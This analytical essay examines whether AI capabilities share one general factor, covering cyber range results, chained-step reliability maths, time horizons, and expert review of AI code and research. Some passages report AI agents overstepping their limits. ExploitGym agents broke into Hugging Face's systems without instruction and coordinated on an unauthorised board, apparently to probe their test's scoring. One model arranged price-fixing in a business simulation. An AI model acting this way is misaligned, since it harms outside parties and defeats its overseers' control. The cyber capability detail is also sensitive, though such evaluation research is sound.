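All of these analyses can detect only the abilities that their tests measure. Two of the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed involve extended work in an environment that responds, though neither resembles a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In Terminal-Bench, a model carries out tasks on a computer's command line, and in τ-Bench it uses software tools while dealing with simulated customers. Their loadings on the general factor are 0.83 and 0.82, compared with 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is about 70% for Terminal-Bench and 67% for τ-Bench. The factor therefore predicts performance on modest agentic tasks fairly well, though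 slightly less well than on science questions.

Neither Krakauer's five core benchmarks nor Kearns's puzzle sets test strategic execution. Epoch's current index, which draws on 59 benchmarks, covers more of it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists APEX-Agents, the game collection BALROG and EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a system learns from repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems struggle to learn this way. The published principal component analysis predates EBR-bench, so it cannot show whether this kind of learning follows the general factor.

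The benchmarks in these analyses include almost no conceptual reasoning. None of the ten in the 156-model analysis, and none of the twelve with the most weight on Epoch's first component, tests whether a model can judge how good an argument is on a question without an answer key. The closest thing in Kearns's data is a puzzle set called "Formal fallacies", but whether an argument is formally valid has a correct answer. Maimon and colleagues report a factor labelled "social and ethical judgment". However, language models proposed the labels after reading summaries of the tasks, and sorting cases into approved categories is a different skill from weighing an objection to a moral theory.

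The closest evidence comes from creative work, which, like conceptual reasoning, has no answer key. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling. A single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance, and leaving out the storytelling tests hardly changed it. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar abstract problems, so the creative tests share something beyond that ability. Conceptual tests might also form their own group, but inventing a story and judging an argument are different enough that the creative result is weak evidence about conceptual tests.

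The first factor could explain most of the variance in a set of benchmarks even if conceptual reasoning were a separate capability and one of the benchmarks tested it. Suppose nine tests of coding, mathematics and science all correlate with each other at 0.8, and a tenth test, on judging arguments, correlates with none of them. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, which is 74% of the variance, almost the same as the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The tenth test forms its own component with an eigenvalue of 1, too small to pass a parallel analysis. The analysis would therefore find a single general factor, and only the tenth test's loading of zero would show that judging arguments is unrelated to that factor.

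## Long coordinated operations in cyber tests and real incidents

Few of the tests in the published factor analyses involve long plans in an environment that reacts, so they provide little evidence about strategic execution. The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity, where evaluators can build a network, let a model attack it and measure how far the attack gets. Some results look like sudden leaps. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company, but a model announced two months later finished it in three attempts out of ten. The later model might have a new ability to plan and run operations, or it might be a little more reliable at things earlier models could already do.

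### What a range adds to single challenges

To attack a whole network, a model has to choose which machine to go after next, remember which passwords work where, and notice when a step has failed. The security company Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers, calls this combination of skills orchestration. A challenge built around a single flaw requires very little of it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark of multi-stage attacks that was developed because models often write code or analyse a network well as separate tasks, but fail when they have to order the tasks, choose between branches or repair their own errors.

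To build its benchmark, Irregular starts from a real attack and works out which decisions the attackers faced. It draws an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to the goal with the conditions for each step, and builds a new network around it so that a model can't succeed by remembering a published challenge. Evaluators then record how each run goes wrong. A model may follow a branch that leads nowhere, drift from what it was doing, or act as if it controlled a machine it never reached. The benchmark did not yet fully cover operations in which several AI agents work together when Irregular described it.

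The Last Ones, the range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests many of the same skills. Its 32 steps fall into nine larger stages, and the attack ends when the model has taken sensitive data out of a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the software around the model summarizes the record during a run, because a run can produce far more text than a model can read at once. A model that forgets a password may therefore have failed because a summary left it out.

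### Results on the ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) expects The Last Ones, a cyber test attack, to take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10.

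AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved at a different point in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. These samples are small. If both versions of Mythos Preview really had a 45% chance of finishing The Last Ones, their number of successes in 10 attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

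Newer models have nearly reached the limit of what the range can measure. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole attack, and TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, a model from outside the leading American companies, completed it. CyScenarioBench still distinguishes between the best models. Epoch AI collected most of the scores below from the developers' publications, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that they are comparable.

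| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent completely took over two simulated networks, one with about 20 machines in seven segments. Neither network had defenders, and AISI's ranges had none either. A plan that works against an undefended network may fail as soon as a person notices the intrusion and changes the passwords.

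### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A high score on a range can come from better strategy or from better technical skill at each step. Technical skill includes finding a weakness in software (vulnerability discovery) and working out how to use it (exploit development). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence on both of these skills.

Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. Most of the tests require a model to build a working exploit, but the index also includes AISI's ranges, so it doesn't measure exploit development alone. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

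The evidence on discovery is much less clear, because every benchmark for it is either saturated or also tests exploitation. Epoch instead counted serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was also giving those companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and older models might have found the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms in curl, a code library that people had already searched with other AI tools.

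Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Part of that improvement probably came from exploit development. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that is good at building exploits can test suspected flaws before reporting them.

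This matters for the larger question because one part of what a cyber score measures apparently improved much more than another within a few months, although the score looks like a measure of one ability. The part that improved more also raised results on the other, and this required no training on discovery.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then

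*P* = *p*ⁿ

A model needs a reliability of about 96.3% per step (0.3^(1/32)) to complete all 32 steps in 30% of attempts, and about 98.4% to complete them in 60%.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

With a 90% chance of success at each step, a model would fail ten attempts in a row about 70% of the time, and evaluators would probably conclude that it couldn't do the attack at all. At 98.4%, it would complete the attack more often than not. The two models in this calculation differ only in how often they make mistakes. Cutting the failure rate per step from 10% to 1.6% is a large improvement and may be hard to achieve, but it needn't involve any kind of planning that the first model lacked.

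The same formula can be turned round to give the length of task that a model completes with a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With the required success rate *s* at 50%, a model that is 99% reliable on each step can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slow when it isn't. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks about ten times longer.

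The results for The Last Ones fit this account fairly well. Under the same assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 completed steps implies a reliability of about 95.3%, and the first Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies about 97.6%. Halving the failure rate would therefore be enough to produce the difference in their progress. Both models finished fewer attempts than these reliabilities predict: Mythos Preview finished 30% rather than 46%, and Opus 4.6 finished none rather than 22%. With ten attempts each, chance could account for either shortfall. Both would also occur if some of the later steps were harder than the rest.

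Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern in different tests. Average success on single tasks rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly changed in avoiding detection. On multi-stage scenarios, it rose from 27% to 59%. However, Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. The single tasks were mostly too easy to show how much Astra's technical skill had improved, so the gain on long scenarios may be due in good part to Astra's ability to complete harder individual steps.

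### Recovery, planning and uneven steps

Results on Cooling Tower show that a "step" isn't a fixed unit of difficulty. The range has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model that is 98.4% reliable on each step should complete all seven 89% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview did so 30% of the time, which corresponds to about 84% per step. Cooling Tower's steps must be much harder on average than those of The Last Ones, or AISI must have divided the attack into larger pieces. A per-step figure such as 98.4% therefore describes a model on a particular range.

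In the simple model, one error ends the attempt, but a real agent can often notice that a step has failed and try again. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and gets one independent second try when it fails, its reliability per step becomes 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. So an agent could do much better on a long task by getting better at noticing its mistakes, even if it made just as many. That would be an improvement in strategic execution, but it would not show up in a test of single steps.

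*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes. The chain formula describes reliability but leaves out the ability to adapt to mistakes.

Retries help less if a model keeps making the same mistake. They may even do harm, because a model reads its own earlier output before it produces more. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half its attempts.

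To find out why, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. When they corrected every one, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. Seeing earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer.

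Those reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at as few as four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, carried out more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The models date from 2025, and keeping a running total is very different from attacking a network. But the experiment shows that models can get much better at long tasks without getting better at planning, because the researchers supplied the plan.

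Planning adds a separate factor to this calculation. If a model picks a workable route with probability *q* and then has to carry out *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, its chance of success is *q* × *p*ⁿ. This cannot exceed *q*, however reliable the steps become. A model that heads for the wrong part of the network half the time will therefore succeed at most half the time, unless it can recognise a dead end and go back. Poor planning is a plausible cause when success on a long task stops rising while success on its individual steps keeps improving.

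AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a similar gap in open-weight models, which anyone can download. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. In both cases, the gap between technical skill and the ability to carry out a long attack was small.

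These results don't prove that skill at single tasks and the ability to carry out a long operation are separate capabilities. By the chain formula, two models with nearly equal scores on single tasks can get very different results over 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which could mean that it lacked the skill for one particular step or that it had lost track of the operation. AISI says it can't tell which from a record of how far each run got. An experimenter could find out by starting runs just after the difficult step, or by giving the model a correct plan and seeing whether it still stalls.

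According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, it is useful to start by assuming that errors are independent, but no one has confirmed this as a law. Long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet predict what shifts a run from one to the other.

### Time horizons

Counting steps works only within a single range. To compare tasks of different kinds, researchers use the time a human would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit research group METR updates with new measurements, sets out the method. METR pays experts to do each task, or estimates how long they would take, and then fits a curve to the model's results:

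chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is measured by how long people take, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work on its own for two hours.

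The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at *h* × 4^(−1/*β*). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, often by a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are not independent measurements. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't become worse at anything.

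Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple reason for the gap. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, fairly close to the 0.25 observed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

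A 50% success rate can also arise from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that on half the tasks of a given kind, a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work without failing, and on the other half a 10% chance. Its average success rate will be 50% on one-hour tasks and (81% + 1%)/2 = 41% on two-hour tasks, not the 25% that a constant 50% risk per hour would give. The risk appears to fall as the work goes on, but only because long successes come almost entirely from the easy half.

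METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third. METR runs each task about six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. Much of its 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks it could do rather than chance. For the tasks it always failed, a longer time horizon would require something the model couldn't yet do, so the argument that small gains in reliability are enough does not apply.

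In 2026 Ord revised his view and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated runs give more information about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, two successes on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task. Using METR's data, Zhao found that for the typical frontier model, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a 1.4-hour task. In Zhao's model, any figure below two hours means that the risk rises during the task, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. It could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they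 become longer for people. The finding is fragile, because it disappears in METR's newer set of tasks when Zhao uses only those that humans actually completed while being timed.

### Whether cyber and software skills grow together

Both AISI and METR find that horizons grow exponentially, so they can summarise progress as a doubling time.

| Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
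| Software (METR) | 50% | Since 2019 | 196.5 days (6.5 months) |
| Software (METR) | 50% | Since 2023 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) |
| Software (METR) | 50% | Since 2024 | 88.6 days (2.9 months) |
| Software (METR's data, AISI's calculation) | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Cyber (AISI) | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months |

The 50% figures come from the January 2026 results of METR (2026). METR (2026) also describes a later correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the doubling time since 2024 was probably a little longer than 88.6 days.

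The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same success rate and nearly the same period. Their half-month difference is well within the uncertainty. AISI's estimate for cyber ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model it leaves out, and its estimate three months before the February calculation was 8 months.

The match between the cyber and software results is only weak evidence that the two skills are one ability. METR's "software" tasks include cybersecurity tasks, so the two sets overlap in subject, and both consist of self-contained technical problems with automatic scoring. AISI's cyber horizon excludes the ranges because there are only two of them, so it measures specific skills such as reverse engineering rather than long operations. The companies that build the leading models may also have put similar effort into coding and security, which could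 explain the match.

A sudden departure from the trend in both areas at once would be better evidence. Mythos Preview was far above the earlier cyber trend, but including it in METR's data shortens the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0. Both sets of tasks were too easy to show the full extent of its abilities. It solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The difference between the two results is therefore only weak evidence that its cyber skills had advanced separately.

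### Two real operations

Evaluators decide in advance what counts as a success on a range. In real operations someone, or something, has to choose the goal.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed it to a group working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The human operators chose the targets and built the framework that directed the model. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

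So people planned the broad sequence, and the model worked out the details within each stage from whatever it found. It also made errors that would ruin a long chain if nobody caught them. It sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its reports. All this comes from the company that makes the model, and the 80% to 90% figure measures the amount of work, which doesn't show who did the difficult thinking. Choosing 30 organisations worth spying on, for example, is much of the strategy but may take little time.

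In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. The agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI had set the original task, but nobody told the agents to target an outside company's systems.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR examined how the agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their collaboration was improvised, at least in the sense that no person had designed it. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and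 less to steal the answers.

Hundreds of agents can succeed as a group even if each one is unreliable. If each has a 1% chance of passing an obstacle, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 700 succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If the successful agent shares its method, the others can all start on the next obstacle. The outcome is therefore weak evidence about how well any one agent can plan. It is better evidence that agents can share results and build on each other's work, an ability that neither AISI's ranges nor CyScenarioBench was designed to measure.

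The agents were supposed to be solving exploit problems, so the whole operation was a mistake by the standard of the task OpenAI had set, though its individual steps may have been competent. OpenAI later recreated the situation with the hardest problems from the same test and decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it is considerably better at cyber tasks. Evidently, a model can be better at carrying out an operation without being more likely to start one nobody asked for.

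### Strategy outside cybersecurity

If strategic execution is a general ability, models that are good at it on a network should also be good at it in other settings, such as business simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and track stock. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

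Andon Labs also runs a version in which several models own competing machines and can write to each other. In that version, Opus 4.6 proposed to its competitors that they all charge the same prices, and they agreed. (Such price-fixing is illegal in most real markets.) It had worked out that cooperation would be profitable and persuaded the others to cooperate, which is a more social kind of strategy than anything in The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 was the strongest model on The Last Ones until Mythos Preview, so the best model of early 2026 at running a business was also among the best at attacking a network. We would expect this if both tasks draw on one general ability, but also if the newest and most expensive model was simply better at everything.

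Results from longer chains of business decisions are less encouraging. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents making production decisions had an average reliability of 0.61 per step. It projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks, 30% for 30 steps and 24% for 100 steps. According to the paper, real results are likely to be worse because the risk of failure increases as a task goes on. Agents that directed their own work could collapse within 16 steps.

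These projections can't come from multiplying 0.61 by itself, since 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. A mixture of very reliable and very unreliable agents would produce a curve that falls quickly and then flattens out, but few of those agents would be close to the 0.61 average. The safer, qualitative conclusion is that agents that do well over a few steps in a business setting may still fail over many. These results also don't show that business is harder for models than cybersecurity, because a production decision and a step in a network attack are not comparable units.

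Time horizons are measured in a common unit, and they differ widely between subjects. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR attributes part of that gap to poor perception. For example, a model might plan a flight booking well but fail because it misreads a button.

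For the same reason, a low score on a long task in a new setting is ambiguous. To test whether the strategy itself carries over, researchers would have to remove the other obstacles, for example by giving the model a written description of the screen. AI systems' trouble learning from repeated attempts at EBR-bench's board game may reflect a more genuine limit on strategy.

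## Work that passes automatic tests but fails expert review

A model that does well at network attacks and badly at business may have faced harder business tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by grading the same work twice. For example, a program tests a model's code, and then an experienced programmer reads the code and decides whether it is good enough to use. The model, the task and the attempt are the same, so any difference between the two grades must come from the graders.

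Experts might be stricter than automatic tests about everything, so a lower pass rate in expert review doesn't by itself show that passing tests and satisfying experts take separate abilities. Better evidence would be whether code that passes its tests is also more likely to have qualities the tests ignore, such as clear documentation. Passing the tests would predict clear documentation if, for example, 60% of the code that passes has it, compared with 20% of the code that fails, but not if both figures are 40%.

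### Code changes in real projects

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 could go into the project without further work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time a typical task had taken from scratch.

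One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in half. The model's version passed all 26 tests and did the same job as the human-written one. But it was longer, didn't use a function in the project that already did part of the work, and lacked adequate tests or documentation.

METR recorded how often each kind of fault appeared:

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
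|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the first row, which covers what the tests were meant to check, shows a large difference. Passing the tests barely predicted the other four qualities. But only four attempts passed, so each one shifts that group's percentages by 25 points, and a moderate relationship could easily have been missed.

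METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used reviewers who would have had to maintain the code, rather than METR's own staff. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without being told who had written them. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

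METR used that 68% to correct for inconsistent reviewers. In round numbers, the models' patches passed the tests in 56 of every 100 attempts, and the maintainers would have merged 21. If maintainers also reject 32% of human work that was good enough to merge, the corrected figure is 21/0.68, or about 31. The gap falls from 35 percentage points to about 24, so inconsistent reviewing explains roughly a third of it. Even after the correction, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

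The correction could be too small, because the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches and approved them for that reason. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

The automatic tests were much more reliable when they failed a patch than when they passed one. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. A patch that passed had roughly even odds of being good.

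### Whether the gap has narrowed

None of the four passing attempts in the first METR study was fit to merge, compared with about half in the second. The difference is not evidence of progress, because the first study's tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the second.

In the later study, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. METR considers this weak evidence. When it kept only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the trend went the other way. The blog Entropic Thoughts concluded from the same data that models hadn't improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that either.

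GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same number of patches that passed the tests (61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than Anthropic's models. Two models can evidently do equally well on automatic tests and still differ in qualities the tests don't measure.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, evaluates newer models' code by maintainers' own criteria for merging. Hyrax (2026), a software blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the benchmark's hardest subset, at 13.4%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement on difficult changes. Determining whether the gap between passing tests and passing expert review has changed would also require a test-based score for the same patches.

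### Where progress is cheap to verify

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report showed that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, for example when rebuilding an existing program, looking for vulnerabilities or making code run faster. They did significantly worse at challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

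METR based this on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies, among other evidence. The benchmarks and challenges were different tasks, so some of the contrast may come from their difficulty rather than from how they were graded. At least one challenge, hacking METR's own infrastructure, was also simple to grade, because a successful break-in can be confirmed afterwards. But an attacker usually has no easy way to find out halfway through whether the plan is working or somebody has noticed.

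MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, provides one of the strongest results on tasks that are easy to verify. A model has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original on any input, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR believe that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule that every test must pass.

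This was not one model's lucky run. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online post about the shortage of hard tests, quotes Epoch's April 2026 announcement that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a toolkit of the same size. The benchmark's developers estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model still failed on the most complex programs.

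Epoch AI explains that the agent can run a tool to check its code against the visible tests as it works. About a third of the tests stay hidden so that a model can't just store the right answers. The visible tests let the agent check its progress at any time, and it can consult the original program whenever it is unsure what its own should do. It still has to design the whole program's structure, which takes a good deal of planning.

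Models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but Epoch doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. It matters more here that MirrorCode compares only outputs, because a rebuilt program could pass every test and still be very hard for anyone else to maintain.

### Two unpublished research questions

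Much of AI research is deciding what to do next, and often no program can check those decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked one or more of the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

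The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ too much from the examples given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For each paper's question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and further credits for experiments.

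The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People helped with only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6.

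The reviewers and the team objected to a number of specific decisions:

- **Choice of data.** The personas agent tested a small set of traits that it seemed to have picked by hand. The TabPFN agent mostly used artificial changes to its data, and brought in real ones only at the end.
- **Giving up too early.** Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and dropped it after a small experiment that could easily have missed a real effect. They then did the same with the next idea, and so ended up with the weakest. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
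- **Conclusions that didn't follow.** After a few failed attempts to find a warning signal inside TabPFN, the agent argued that no such signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".
- **Response to criticism.** When AI reviewers attacked the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither started again, although the TabPFN agent had discarded all six of its approaches with more than 100 hours left.
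- **Use of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviews still recommended rejection.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first setup had caused the failure. This agent found a real dataset to work with, a clear improvement. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

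Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge. The team has released the reviews, and for the paper that is now public, readers can judge the agent's work themselves. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

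### Research tasks that succeed with human help

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), when its own researchers used agents in the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish.

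So even on tasks with a checkable outcome, success often involved human steering. But an intervention may have been a vital correction or a small clarification, and the figure doesn't show how many of these agents would have failed without one. OpenAI also reports that high-level planning is only a minimal share of what its agents write, and that people still choose which ideas to pursue. This fits the finding that agents are better at engineering than at choosing its direction. It could also mean that researchers prefer to make those choices themselves.

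### What could explain the rejections

Expert reviewers often disagree, so the work may have been better than its grades suggest. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A quarter of decisions in dispute means each committee accepted about 12.5% of papers that the other rejected. If that was half of what each committee accepted, the acceptance rate was about 25%. At that rate, two ordinary human submissions would both fail about 56% of the time (0.75²).

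Two rejections are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The low scores and the reasons for them are stronger evidence, particularly because the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. For code, METR's correction shows that disagreement among reviewers explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

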